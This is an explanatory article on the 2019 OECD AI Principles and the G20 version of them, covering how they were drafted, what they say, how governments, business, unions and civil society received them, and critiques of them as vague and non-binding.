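# Reception and critiques of the OECD AI Principles, 2019 to 2020

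## What the OECD and the G20 agreed in 2019

The OECD AI Principles are ten short provisions on artificial intelligence. Five are principles for the people and organisations that build and use AI systems, and five are recommendations to governments. They form the core of the OECD Recommendation on AI, which 42 governments adopted in Paris on 22 May 2019. The OECD counts the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Less than three weeks later, ministers of the G20, a forum of major economies, attached a version of the same ten provisions to their own statement. Neither text is legally binding, but companies, trade unions, civil society groups, officials and scholars commented extensively on both over the next year and a half. Many of their judgements depend on exactly who agreed to what.

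### What a Recommendation commits a country to

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961, is where mostly wealthy democracies compare their policies and agree on common standards. In May 2019 it had 36 members, including the United States, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Turkey and most of the European Union. Its governing Council can adopt either Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which bind no one but carry political weight. In the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD says Recommendations have "great moral force" and that it expects adherents, the countries that have signed up, to do their utmost to carry them out. Members that do not intend to do so usually abstain, although no rule obliges them to. All 36 members signed up to the AI Recommendation.

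The OECD has since described the commitment in slightly weaker terms. The notes to the current edition of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) refer to a "political commitment" and to adherents doing their best. Neither version creates legal consequences for a country that does nothing. In its press release on the day of adoption, the OECD (2019) addressed the concern that this would make the principles ineffective by pointing to its privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

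### From expert group to Council

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017 before it decided to write a standard. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, a committee of governments, agreed to form an expert group to scope principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption. The group, known as AIGO, had more than 50 members and met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019.

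Alessandro Gasparotti, an analyst at the German think tank cep, worked out the make-up of the group from its members' official biographies. *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (Gasparotti, 2019) compares it with the make-up of the expert group that wrote the European Union's April 2019 ethics guidelines.

| Affiliation | AIGO (OECD) | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 46% | 0% |
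| Research | 18% | 16% |
| Industry | 15% | 42% |
| Universities | 14% | 26% |
| Civil society | 7% | 16% |

These are shares of affiliations, not people, because Gasparotti counted anyone who fitted two groups in both. He put AIGO at 56 members, supported by 17 outside experts. He had no separate category for trade unions, though the OECD lists them among the sectors that took part. The European Commission, UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE also had people in the group, and all three produced their own AI guidelines.

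Gasparotti thought the most striking difference between the two bodies was the large share of government representatives. This seems to have had little effect on the substance, because he found that the two documents did not differ on any major provision. The EU guidelines were longer and came with a questionnaire for developers.

The table also covers only the first stage. The experts in AIGO handed over a final document, which the governments on the committee then used to develop the Recommendation and settle its wording, in consultation with other OECD bodies. The committee approved a final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019 and sent it to the Council, which adopted it at its annual ministerial meeting two months later. Adoption came a year after the decision to form the group.

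Six countries outside the OECD signed on the same day: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe reported at the time that the United States had signed and China had not. It also noted that some EU states were missing, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. None of those three belonged to the OECD. The European Commission still backed the text, and by 2020 Malta and Ukraine had also signed, bringing the number of adherents to 44.

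### The five principles

The Recommendation opens with definitions. In the 2019 wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of human-defined objectives. "AI actors" are those actively involved in a system's life cycle, from design and data collection through testing to day-to-day operation, and expressly include organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that includes everyone AI affects, directly or indirectly. The Recommendation does not define its central term, "trustworthy AI", which Gasparotti took to mean AI that complies with the principles.

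Governments that adhere undertake to promote and implement five principles, and the Recommendation calls on AI actors to do the same according to their roles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. All stakeholders should steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities, less inequality and the protection of natural environments.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. At every stage of a system's life, AI actors should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. These include privacy, non-discrimination, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. AI actors should also put safeguards in place, and the one example given is "capacity for human determination", that is, room for a person to decide.
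3. Transparency and explainability. AI actors should provide enough information for people to understand AI in general, to know when they are dealing with an AI system (at work too), and to understand an outcome that affects them. Someone whom the outcome harms should be able to challenge it, on the basis of a plain account of the factors and the logic behind it.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, whether in normal use, under foreseeable misuse or in other adverse conditions. AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and should manage risks continuously at each phase of the life cycle.
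5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respect of the other four principles.

The principles use "should" throughout. The second, third and fourth qualify their duties with the phrase "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", and the fifth uses a close variant. What a company or public agency should do therefore depends on its role, the setting and what is technically feasible at the time. The third principle includes a ground for challenging a decision but names no body to hear the challenge.

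### The five recommendations to governments

The second half of the OECD text covers national policy, with special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises. It recommends that governments consider long-term public investment in AI research, including research on AI's social, legal and ethical implications, and encourage private investment. The same recommendation covers open datasets that are representative and respect privacy. The next recommendation concerns a "digital ecosystem", meaning infrastructure and ways of sharing AI knowledge. It suggests data trusts, in which a trustee looks after data on behalf of others.

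Under the third recommendation, which deals with regulation, governments should help AI systems move from research into use and consider controlled environments in which developers can test them. They should also review their policy and regulatory frameworks, as appropriate, "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". No provision calls for prohibiting a use of AI or requiring a licence for one.

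The fourth recommendation, on work, covers training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and a fair transition for workers, which governments should pursue partly through social dialogue (talks with employers and unions). It also covers worker safety and job quality where AI is already in use. The last recommendation is to co-operate across borders, including with developing countries, on sharing knowledge and on global technical standards.

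Under the fifth recommendation, governments should develop internationally comparable metrics of AI research, development and deployment, and gather evidence on how far countries have put the principles into practice. The Council also instructed the OECD's digital economy committee to write practical guidance on implementation and to report on its progress by the end of December 2019. The committee was also to run a forum where countries could exchange experience, and to monitor implementation and report on it within five years. Much of this work was to run through an online observatory, then planned for late 2019. Gasparotti remarked that no timetable existed for releasing the practical guidance, which is correct, although the committee did have the December deadline for its progress report.

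### The G20 version

In 2019 the G20 consisted of nineteen countries and the European Union. Thirteen of the nineteen had signed the OECD Recommendation in May. The other six, none of them OECD members, were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China, one of the two leading countries in AI, and Russia mattered most to contemporaries judging whether an agreement was global. Japan, which held the G20 presidency that year, had signed the OECD text. The G20 was the way for principles like the OECD's to reach governments that had taken no part in adopting that text.

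G20 trade and digital economy ministers met at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. In their statement (G20, 2019), they committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI, "guided by" G20 AI Principles that they drew from the OECD Recommendation and described as non-binding. The annex to the statement reproduces the OECD's five principles and five recommendations nearly word for word, apart from American spelling. In the annex's opening sentence, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1 but "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2.

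In diplomatic usage, taking note of a text means acknowledging it without approving it. The ministers' statement is consistent with this reading, since it describes the second half as guidance for policy makers to consider. China, Russia and the others thus supported principles about how AI actors should behave, but only acknowledged a list of things governments should do.

The annex is also shorter than the OECD text, and some of what is missing matters:

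- It has no definitions. Under the OECD's definition a police force that operates a facial recognition system is an AI actor, and so should respect human rights and democratic values. The G20 annex uses the same term and leaves its meaning open.
- It has no clause in which governments undertake to implement anything, and no invitation to other countries to join.
- It has none of the instructions on follow-up. The provision on metrics survives, but it sits in the half that the G20 only noted, and no committee has the job of monitoring or reporting.

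The recommendations also no longer include the special attention to small firms. The ministers' statement mentions small firms elsewhere, but its description of the annex emphasizes developing countries and underrepresented populations.

The G20 leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. Their declaration has one sentence on the principles, in which they commit to a human-centred approach and "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles" (G20, 2019). Japan's foreign ministry included the principles among the summit's annexes in its list of *Outcome Documents*. The leaders may have deliberately chosen "welcome" as a weaker word than "endorse". In the next paragraph they "endorse" principles on infrastructure investment "as our common strategic direction and high aspiration", and they later endorse principles on protecting whistleblowers.

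Commentators often missed the distinction. The lawyer Jay Modrall wrote in Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ministers had endorsed both the OECD principles and the Recommendation. Gasparotti went further and inferred from the words "drawn from" that the G20 had given the OECD text "a complete endorsement". The phrase "takes note of" rules that out for half of the text. The OECD itself wrote in the background note to the Recommendation that the leaders welcomed the G20 principles, but on a page of its AI website that they endorsed them.

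Gasparotti did not think the endorsement reflected real agreement. He noted that the same paragraph of the Osaka declaration includes praise for regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under relaxed rules, and he feared that countries would use them to avoid common standards. This is weak evidence of a split between the G20 and the OECD, because the OECD's third recommendation already included controlled testing environments.

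The six countries joined in the G20 texts without becoming adherents of the OECD Recommendation or taking on any of its expectations about implementation. At their South African summit in November 2025, G20 leaders reaffirmed the AI principles the six had accepted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

### Revisions and present membership

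The OECD Council revised the Recommendation on 8 November 2023 to include generative AI in the definition of an AI system. On 3 May 2024, it added provisions on disinformation and on overriding or shutting down systems that behave in undesired ways. Critiques from 2019 and 2020 therefore address the original wording.

The OECD now gives the number of adherents as 47, but the correct figure may be 48. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 update, also gave 47, including the European Union. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD. Those ten and the OECD's present 38 members would make 48.

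## Why governments, business, unions and civil society welcomed the principles

The United States government, business associations, trade unions and privacy groups all welcomed the Recommendation within days of its adoption, though their reasons partly conflicted. American officials thought the text favoured light regulation, while union leaders thought it gave governments a basis for regulating.

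### The United States

The Trump administration's endorsement was newsworthy because, as National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019) pointed out, the administration had been pulling away from the Paris climate accord, NATO and the United Nations. It had also just declined to back the Christchurch Call, an appeal against online extremism led by New Zealand and France. Politico's Janosch Delcker wrote in *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) that the administration had "finally found an international agreement it can support". The United States had never endorsed international guidelines on AI before. In Fortune's newsletter *Data Sheet*, Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", but thought that joining other countries on important policy frameworks was "undeniably better" than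 staying out.

Concern about European privacy law was one likely motive for American involvement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since 2018 and looked likely to become a global standard. According to Delcker, this alarmed American officials, who reportedly responded by stepping up their work with the OECD on AI. An OECD official gave the National Observer much the same account. Neither article quotes an American official on this, so the motive is plausible but not established.

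Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, explained the American position in a speech in Paris on the eve of adoption. The full text is on LittleSis, an online database about powerful people. He said the Recommendation "calls for flexible, light touch policy environments", but the Recommendation does not contain those words. The nearest provision is the third recommendation to governments, on adapting regulation to encourage innovation, which a government could do by adding rules as well as by removing them.

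Kratsios also changed the list of values, leaving non-discrimination, social justice and labour rights out of his democratic principles but including respect for intellectual property and "free, fair, and reciprocal markets". He warned that rushing into "onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand America's competitive edge to authoritarian governments.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on internet policy, published a note on the day of adoption. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Fiona Alexander (2019) said that the agreement matched the president's February executive order on American leadership in AI. Alexander valued the OECD as a place where the United States could keep promoting "a pro-innovation agenda".

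OECD staff took a similar position. Anne Carblanc, who ran the division that developed the principles, told Delcker it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate", and that existing national and human rights law already covered much of the technology. Carblanc also told the National Observer that the United States had made compromises throughout the negotiations, though the article does not specify them.

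In late 2019 Kratsios, by then the federal chief technology officer, predicted that principles like the OECD's would "seep into" American regulatory policy, HSToday reported. In January 2020 the White House issued its own ten principles for federal agencies, in which it warned against over-regulating AI, according to Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020).

### The contrast with China

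Much of the press coverage focused on who was outside the agreement. MIT Technology Review wrote that the principles seemed to contrast with China's use of AI, especially for face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups. The National Observer wrote that China "sees AI through different eyes". The headline of Gary Flood's *OECD leads push for international ethics of AI standards* (2019), in the British trade press, included the claim that "China refuses to play". The article reports that China had not signed but offers no evidence that it had refused. China joined the G20 statement ten days after the article appeared.

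American officials drew the contrast more sharply as the year went on. Kratsios described the principles as "underpinned by American values" and set them against China's surveillance of its people, in the remarks HSToday reported. Robert Strayer of the State Department made a similar case in November 2019 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. In the session transcript, IGF's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he described two paths for AI, one of which followed "our shared values". He said that on the other path, governments were using facial recognition to help send people to camps, and that more than a million people were in such camps in China.

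Strayer also praised Japan for the G20 principles, which China had accepted. The session's moderator, Yoichi Iida, had led the G20 talks for Japan. He called the two sets of principles "identical" and was pleased to have reached an agreement with the Chinese government. A Chinese speaker then used much the same vocabulary (trustworthy, responsible, human-centric) to describe her country's own principles.

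Governments used AI in different ways, but the Recommendation barely reflects this. No provision deals specifically with facial recognition, mass surveillance or the scoring of citizens. A government can support human rights and the rule of law in general terms without conceding that any particular system violates them.

### Business

The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), the American affiliate of the OECD's business advisory body BIAC, welcomed the absence of detailed rules. USCIB (2019) wrote, "Importantly, these principles are not prescriptive." It also approved of the role they gave governments, which was to create an enabling environment for research and innovation. But its president, Peter Robinson, thought the safeguards for human-centred values were perhaps the most important part.

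BSA (2019), the software industry's trade association, strongly supported the principles and noted that its own five "pillars" for responsible AI were "closely aligned" with them. Companies that already endorsed such pillars would have had little to change.

BIAC, now called Business at OECD, had a broader commercial reason for welcoming the principles. In 2019 it argued that agreement among all stakeholders could build trust in new technologies and so promote their adoption. The principles do not seem to have been contentious among its members. Its *Top 10 business priorities* (2019), written for the May ministerial meeting, contains one approving sentence on AI guidance but detailed demands on tax and cross-border data flows.

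At the IGF session, Microsoft's Carolyn Nguyen, who had served on the OECD expert group AIGO, said the "really unique" feature of the principles was their recognition that responsibility extends beyond the technology provider to those who deploy, operate and maintain a system. Her point has merit because a hospital or an employer often decides how a system affects people, although a large supplier has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with its customers.

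### Trade unions

The OECD's trade union advisory body, TUAC, had worked on the text with UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition" through social dialogue* welcomed above all the commitment to a fair transition for workers and the use of social dialogue to achieve it. TUAC added that the principles recognised unions as a relevant stakeholder. This is a generous interpretation, since the provisions on work refer to "stakeholders" and "social dialogue" but do not name unions.

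Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, went further, saying in a union statement that AI "should not be self-regulated and left to the big tech companies" and that the principles created "a much needed regulatory framework for national governments". This is close to the opposite of what Kratsios and USCIB had praised. Both sides could read the text as supporting their view because, as Delcker observed, it leaves open whether AI needs binding rules. Hoffman's colleague Christina Colclough described a more modest use for the principles, which was to hold governments to account for putting them into action.

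The unions also listed what still needed attention:

- Transparency about algorithms that set prices, and through them wages, on online platforms.
- Liability when a machine's behaviour harms workers' physical or mental health.
- Protection of workers' data, and standards for monitoring performance through devices such as sensors and smart gloves.
- Bias in AI systems used in human resources.

The Recommendation touches on some of this in general terms, for instance by listing privacy and bias among the risks to manage. It omits liability and the unions' largest demand, that workers and their representatives should negotiate the goals of a technology from the beginning. The social dialogue in the OECD text concerns what governments do about the transition and gives workers no say over what an employer installs. TUAC also asked for union representation on the planned AI observatory.

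### Civil society and the Universal Guidelines

Civil society groups brought their own draft to the OECD. The Public Voice, a coalition set up by the American privacy group EPIC, released the twelve principles of its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels in October 2018. CSISAC, the civil society advisory body at the OECD, promoted them while the expert group was at work.

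EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, put the case to an OECD strategy meeting in Paris in November 2018. In *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation* (Rotenberg, 2018), he called for "red lines" that governments should not cross, whatever the promised benefits. According to EPIC, he urged the OECD in March 2019 to adopt a "bold" framework, days before its digital economy committee approved the final draft.

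A comparison with the adopted text gives a fair idea of how far this succeeded.

| Issue | Universal Guidelines (2018) | OECD Recommendation (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Individuals have a right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind an AI decision that concerns them | People whom an outcome harms should be able to challenge it, using plain information on the factors and logic |
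| Human determination | Individuals have a right to a final determination by a person | "Capacity for human determination" is an example of a safeguard, as appropriate to the context |
| Secret profiling | No institution may maintain a secret profiling system | No ban, but AI actors should make people aware of their interactions with AI |
| Unitary scoring | No national government may maintain a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents | No provision |
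| Loss of human control | The institution must terminate the system | No duty to terminate; the definition of the life cycle mentions that a decision to retire a system can come at any point in operation |

Civil society had the most success on explanation. The Public Voice's text and the OECD's both use the words "the factors" and "the logic", which suggests influence but does not prove it, and the OECD version adds a ground for challenging the outcome. The OECD text also includes the phrase "human determination", but not the right to it. That right was less absolute than it looks. In its explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice accepted that a human cannot decide each action of a self-driving car in advance, and asked for a person to assess the outcome when an automated system fails, which the OECD text does not guarantee either.

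The OECD principles left out both bans and the duty to terminate. Rotenberg had described the ban on unitary scoring as "perhaps the most important principle", and quoted warnings about China's social credit score to explain why it was urgent. Including that ban would have given the contrast with China a firm basis in the text. It would probably also have made the G20 agreement harder to reach, although there is no public evidence that negotiators left it out for that reason. The duty to terminate had more success later, through the shutdown provision of 2024.

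EPIC still welcomed the result. In *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), it credited civil society with "a key role" in developing the principles and repeated Rotenberg's call for democratic countries to establish red lines for certain uses of AI. CSISAC published the same statement word for word as *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), so the two count as one reaction. Two days later, EPIC was still proposing the Universal Guidelines as the basis for AI legislation.

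On 6 November 2019 EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, against HireVue, a company that used an algorithm to assess job applicants. In the complaint, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, EPIC described the OECD principles as "minimal standards" and the Universal Guidelines as "recommended standards", and argued that HireVue had not shown it met either. In February 2020 EPIC asked the FTC to make rules for commercial AI and to enforce the standards in both documents. EPIC was therefore using principles that the White House valued for their light touch to seek regulation in the United States.

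### Newman's case for the principles

Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest early argument for taking the principles seriously. In *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, published in The Hill the week after their adoption, she conceded that readers might be tired of non-binding AI principles but thought it would be a mistake to ignore the OECD's.

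Newman argued first that the Recommendation had wide reach. It had united countries across regions at a time when governments were wary of international agreements, and any country that shared democratic values could join, whereas the EU's guidelines might struggle to spread beyond Europe. Newman also saw the agreement as "a powerful counter-narrative" to talk of an AI cold war. That conclusion is weak because China had not signed, and Kratsios, whose speech Newman quoted with approval, had presented the agreement as one among "like-minded democracies" with authoritarian rivals. The G20 text of the following month is better evidence for the claim.

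The second argument was that the principles strengthened the place of values in AI policy. Newman thought this mattered most for the United States, where the administration had concentrated on security and economics until its American AI Initiative of February 2019. The language did shift, but Kratsios's list, which included markets but not social justice, suggests that agreement on "values" concealed some disagreement about which ones.

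Newman also found the principles surprisingly comprehensive. Many national strategies dealt mainly with research and development, whereas the OECD's ten provisions ranged from inclusive growth to safety. They also required continual assessment of risks, because new ones could emerge unexpectedly. The unions' list and the fate of the Universal Guidelines show the drawback of this breadth, since the text covers most subjects but often omits the specific duty that those most concerned had wanted.

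After adopting the principles, countries still had to build them into their own policies. Newman argued that if even a few of the most powerful OECD members did so, they might have enough influence over the multinational companies leading AI development to set a worldwide standard.

### Praise from the drafters

Most of the praise came from people and organisations that had helped to produce the text. American officials had worked on the draft, so Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* called their support "not a big surprise". USCIB's members, Microsoft, the unions and civil society had also taken part. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a member of AIGO, called the final version "strong" in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (Dixon, 2019). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which published the academic explainer *What are the OECD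 Principles on AI?* (2019), had two staff members in the expert group. BSA and Newman are the main exceptions, since neither claimed a part in the drafting.

The statements welcoming the principles are therefore weaker evidence of the text's quality than their number suggests. They are stronger evidence that the OECD had kept a broad coalition together. Participants were also well placed to know what they had failed to obtain, and both the unions and EPIC made further demands on the day of adoption.

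Rights groups outside the OECD's advisory bodies are largely absent from the record. Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch seem to have published no statement on the Recommendation at the time. Amnesty and Access Now had launched their own Toronto Declaration on machine learning in 2018, based on "binding human rights laws", according to RightsCon. Amnesty relied on that declaration again, along with United Nations standards for business, when the White House invited comments on its draft AI guidance. In its *Comment on Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2020), Amnesty asked for an explicit right to remedy and a ban on fully autonomous weapons, neither of which the OECD text contains. The recorded reaction therefore leans towards insiders, though the silence of these groups is not evidence that they opposed the Recommendation.

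## Criticism of the text as vague and non-binding

Critics of the Recommendation made two complaints, often without distinguishing them. They said that its wording is too loose to test whether a company or government complies, and that nothing obliges either to comply. These problems are separate, since a law that requires "reasonable care" is binding but vague, while a voluntary engineering standard can specify the size of a screw to a fraction of a millimetre.

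### Clarke's score of 20 out of 50

The most detailed criticism of the wording appeared on 26 May 2019, four days after adoption. Roger Clarke (2019), an Australian consultant and visiting professor of cyberspace law, checked the OECD's five principles against his own list of 50. He found 20 of the 50 (40%) in the OECD text, compared with 37 (74%) in the ethics guidelines that the EU's expert group had published in April.

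Clarke described in *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (Clarke, 2019) how he made the list. He collected 30 documents, 22 on AI and eight on the ethics of information technology more generally. Nine came from governmental bodies, seven from companies and industry associations, six from non-governmental organisations, and the rest from academics and from professional or joint associations. He broke the documents into separate propositions, sorted these into ten themes and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Justify objectives". He gave a document a full point for an instruction if it contained the idea, even if the wording was partial or weak.

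Clarke marked every match in the OECD text. Sorted by theme, his matches show where the gaps lie:

| Theme | Instructions on the list | Found in the OECD principles |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing impacts | 9 | 2 |
| Complementing humans | 2 | 1 |
| Human control | 7 | 3 |
| Safety and well-being | 6 | 3 |
| Human values and rights | 6 | 3 |
| Transparency and auditability | 3 | 3 |
| Quality assurance | 9 | 2 |
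| Robustness and resilience | 4 | 2 |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 |
| Enforcement and sanctions | 2 | 0 |

Many of the 30 missing instructions cover what an organisation would do before or after it puts a system into use. Beforehand, it would justify the system's objectives, consult the people affected, involve them in the design and consider less harmful ways of reaching the same goal. Afterwards, it would test whether the results are valid, audit its safeguards and recover quickly from incidents. The OECD principles also lack any instruction against deceiving people or manipulating vulnerable ones. Clarke called three of the missing instructions "vital": ensuring that anyone can find out which organisation is responsible, ensuring that complaints and redress work in practice, and complying with outside rulings.

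The list is Clarke's own, and every item on it has equal weight, so ensuring human control over AI counts for as much as promoting freedom of movement. Two instructions on data security are nearly identical, and the OECD earned both points from the same clauses. Clarke conceded that five of the 20 matches fell short of what he was asking for, and excluding them would lower the score to 15. But he gave no points for freedom of movement or freedom of expression, although the OECD's general commitment to human rights covers both. Adding those two points to the original 20 would raise the score to 22.

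Clarke's comparison favours the EU guidelines because they and an earlier draft were among the 30 sources that helped shape his scoring list. The OECD text came out too late to be included. A longer document also has more room to cover the list's 50 items. Clarke called the OECD's result "very low", but his 30 sources averaged 10 out of 50, and only three scored above 40%, including the EU guidelines and their draft. His evaluation is therefore more useful for identifying gaps in the OECD text than for grading it.

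### What a developer could do and still comply

Under the second principle, AI actors should have safeguards, such as "capacity for human determination", that suit the context and are "consistent with the state of art". Clarke counted this as a match for his instruction that a person should review decisions before anyone acts on them, but he gave three reasons why it falls short: the clause requires the capacity for review but not the review itself, it mentions that capacity only as an example, and it excuses organisations whose technology is not up to the task.

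A bank that uses an AI system to refuse loans could give its staff an override button and never ask anyone to press it, since the capacity for human determination would still exist. It could also leave out the button and rely on a monthly statistical check, since the clause mentions human determination only as an example of a safeguard. If someone objected, the bank could argue from context that it handles too many applications to review each one, or from the state of the art that no available technique lets a reviewer see why the system refused a particular person. A critic would struggle to prove from this clause alone that the bank was in breach.

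The Recommendation's five principles are meant to be considered as a whole, and the others limit the bank's options a little. The bank should still give a rejected applicant plain information on the factors and logic behind the refusal, and keep its decisions traceable. "State of art" can also make a duty stricter over time, because a bank that ignored a review method in common use elsewhere would no longer be consistent with it. Clarke considered the phrase only as an excuse. But the duties to explain refusals and keep decisions traceable carry similar qualifiers, and since no outside body interprets them, the bank decides for itself what they require.

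### The comparison with the EU guidelines

Gasparotti took a similar view of the wording in his July 2019 comparison for cep. The OECD principles fit on one page, while the EU guidelines run to 38. The EU's expert group began with four ethical principles, found them hard to apply, and turned them into seven requirements. It also added a questionnaire that developers could use to check a product against each requirement. The OECD text stopped at principles, which Gasparotti thought made it difficult for developers to assess whether they complied.

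Gasparotti found no major provision on which the two documents differ, while Clarke scored them 20 and 37, because the two men were measuring different things. Gasparotti asked whether each of the seven EU requirements would fit under one of the OECD's five headings, and all of them did. Clarke looked for particular duties. The EU guidelines, for instance, include an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops it. Gasparotti's table matches this with the OECD's general duty to respect human rights, which contains no such step. The two texts thus share broad aims but differ on what developers should do to meet them.

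Gasparotti called the requirements in the EU guidelines "more precise – yet still vague", and expected companies to have considerable discretion under either the guidelines or the OECD Principles.

He nevertheless opposed making such rules binding, because removing the ambiguities would take a long time while the technology kept changing, and because binding rules would put Europe at a further disadvantage against the United States and China. He cited AI investment in 2016 of about €2.6 billion in Europe, €8 billion in Asia and €15 billion in North America. These figures show that Europe was behind before any such rules existed, but not what effect the rules would have. His first reason is stronger, and it connects the complaint that the OECD text is vague with the complaint that it is non-binding. If developers cannot tell whether they comply with a principle, a court would have trouble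 too, so making the principle binding would achieve little until its wording was more exact.

### Sandboxes and "fluffy stuff"

Gasparotti's main worry about legal force was the regulatory sandbox, which he described as a temporary way for national governments to get around existing standards. He feared that governments might use it to suspend even their own data protection laws to help AI development. He concluded that endorsing broad, non-binding standards that states could evade in this way was "not a leap forward" for global regulation.

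The argument applies better to data protection law than to the OECD principles, because a government needs a sandbox only to relax a binding rule and can depart from a non-binding principle by doing nothing. Gasparotti gave no example of a government using a sandbox this way. He also objected to binding rules, which left better voluntary guidance as the only remedy, and he suggested that the OECD base its guidance on the EU's requirements and questionnaire.

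In Fortune, Pressman and Lashinsky were blunter, although they approved of American participation. They called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" and compared them to "an international bureaucrat's version of motherhood and apple pie", meaning things that no one could oppose. Their verdict takes up a few sentences of a newsletter and rests on phrases such as "inclusive growth". It describes the first principle fairly, but it fits less well with the third, under which people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

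### Whether principles change practice

Scholars also had doubts about AI principles in general. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) opened with the OECD Recommendation and noted that its values were not new. The Recommendation was the latest of more than 70 documents on AI ethics in three years, most of which shared the same few themes. Morley and colleagues valued this agreement as a common benchmark and hoped it would reduce "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles justify what it already does.

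Morley and her co-authors called the consensus among AI ethics documents "fragile". The documents used slightly different terms, so their drafters might not have meant the same things, and because the principles had no legal grounding, any country or company could switch to a more convenient set. They added that agreement had not yet changed how people designed algorithms. They cited a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help them with ethical questions, and argued that the field should move from the "what" of ethics to the "how".

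Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why this might be difficult. He noted that AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, which do influence what doctors do, and asked whether AI had the conditions that make them work in medicine. He found four missing:

- Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put patients' interests first. AI companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders.
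- Medicine has centuries of professional norms, which the profession has revised after its worst failures. AI developers come from many fields with no common account of good conduct.
- Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways to turn principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes.
- Medical bodies can discipline those who break the rules, whereas AI development has no comparable system of accountability.

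Mittelstadt's point about translation applies most directly to the OECD text. Before an engineer can turn "fairness" into a rule, someone has to choose what it means in that setting. An employer might want a hiring tool to select equal shares of men and women, or to make equally few mistakes about each, and a tool that does one may fail at the other. Anyone who endorsed fairness could still reject either rule. Agreement on a principle therefore does not justify the requirements that a developer later derives from it, and Mittelstadt warned against treating a high-level compromise as real consensus. In May 2019, for example, the White House and UNI Global Union drew opposite conclusions from the OECD text.

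Neither paper measured what companies or governments did after adopting principles. Both came from the Oxford Internet Institute, so they are not entirely independent. Mittelstadt's comparison is about developers, whereas the OECD's adherents are governments, which can pass laws and create regulators. He accepted that if AI ethics led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data is processed by companies, the principles-based approach would count as a success.

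### The case for a general text

Writing for Informa Connect in June 2019, Jay Modrall defended the OECD principles on similar grounds. He said it was understandable, but a mistake, to pay little attention to general, non-binding texts. He argued that the principles reflected political pressure for regulation, and that those on transparency, explainability and accountability were suited to use in new laws. Legislators would still have to decide most of what the OECD had left open, such as how much explanation is enough and who hears a complaint.

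Another defence is that only a general text could have won American support. Clarke criticised the text but offered this defence as the optimistic view of his results, noting that the OECD had expressed a moderate share of his 50 principles reasonably well and that the United States, which he regarded as an outlier on corporate responsibility, had signed. The White House's praise for a "light touch" makes it plausible that stricter wording would have put American support at risk, but no public negotiating record shows which provisions the Americans would have refused.

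*The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) calls the OECD Recommendation "a brief and general document" and notes that it mentions gender once, in a list of inequalities to reduce. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has a detailed set of policies on gender, and it applies to all 194 of the organisation's member states. Detail therefore does not prevent wide agreement. However, the United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and was not a member when it adopted the text, so the adoption does not show that the country would have accepted that much detail.

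The OECD defended the general wording, arguing that a flexible standard could "stand the test of time". The record since then partly supports this. The five principles are still in place, but the OECD had to replace the definition of an AI system, one of the more exact parts of the text, after four years, partly because of generative AI. Yet when the OECD reviewed the Recommendation in 2024, it found that some provisions needed clearer substance and that changes were needed to make implementation easier, much the same complaint that critics had made in 2019.

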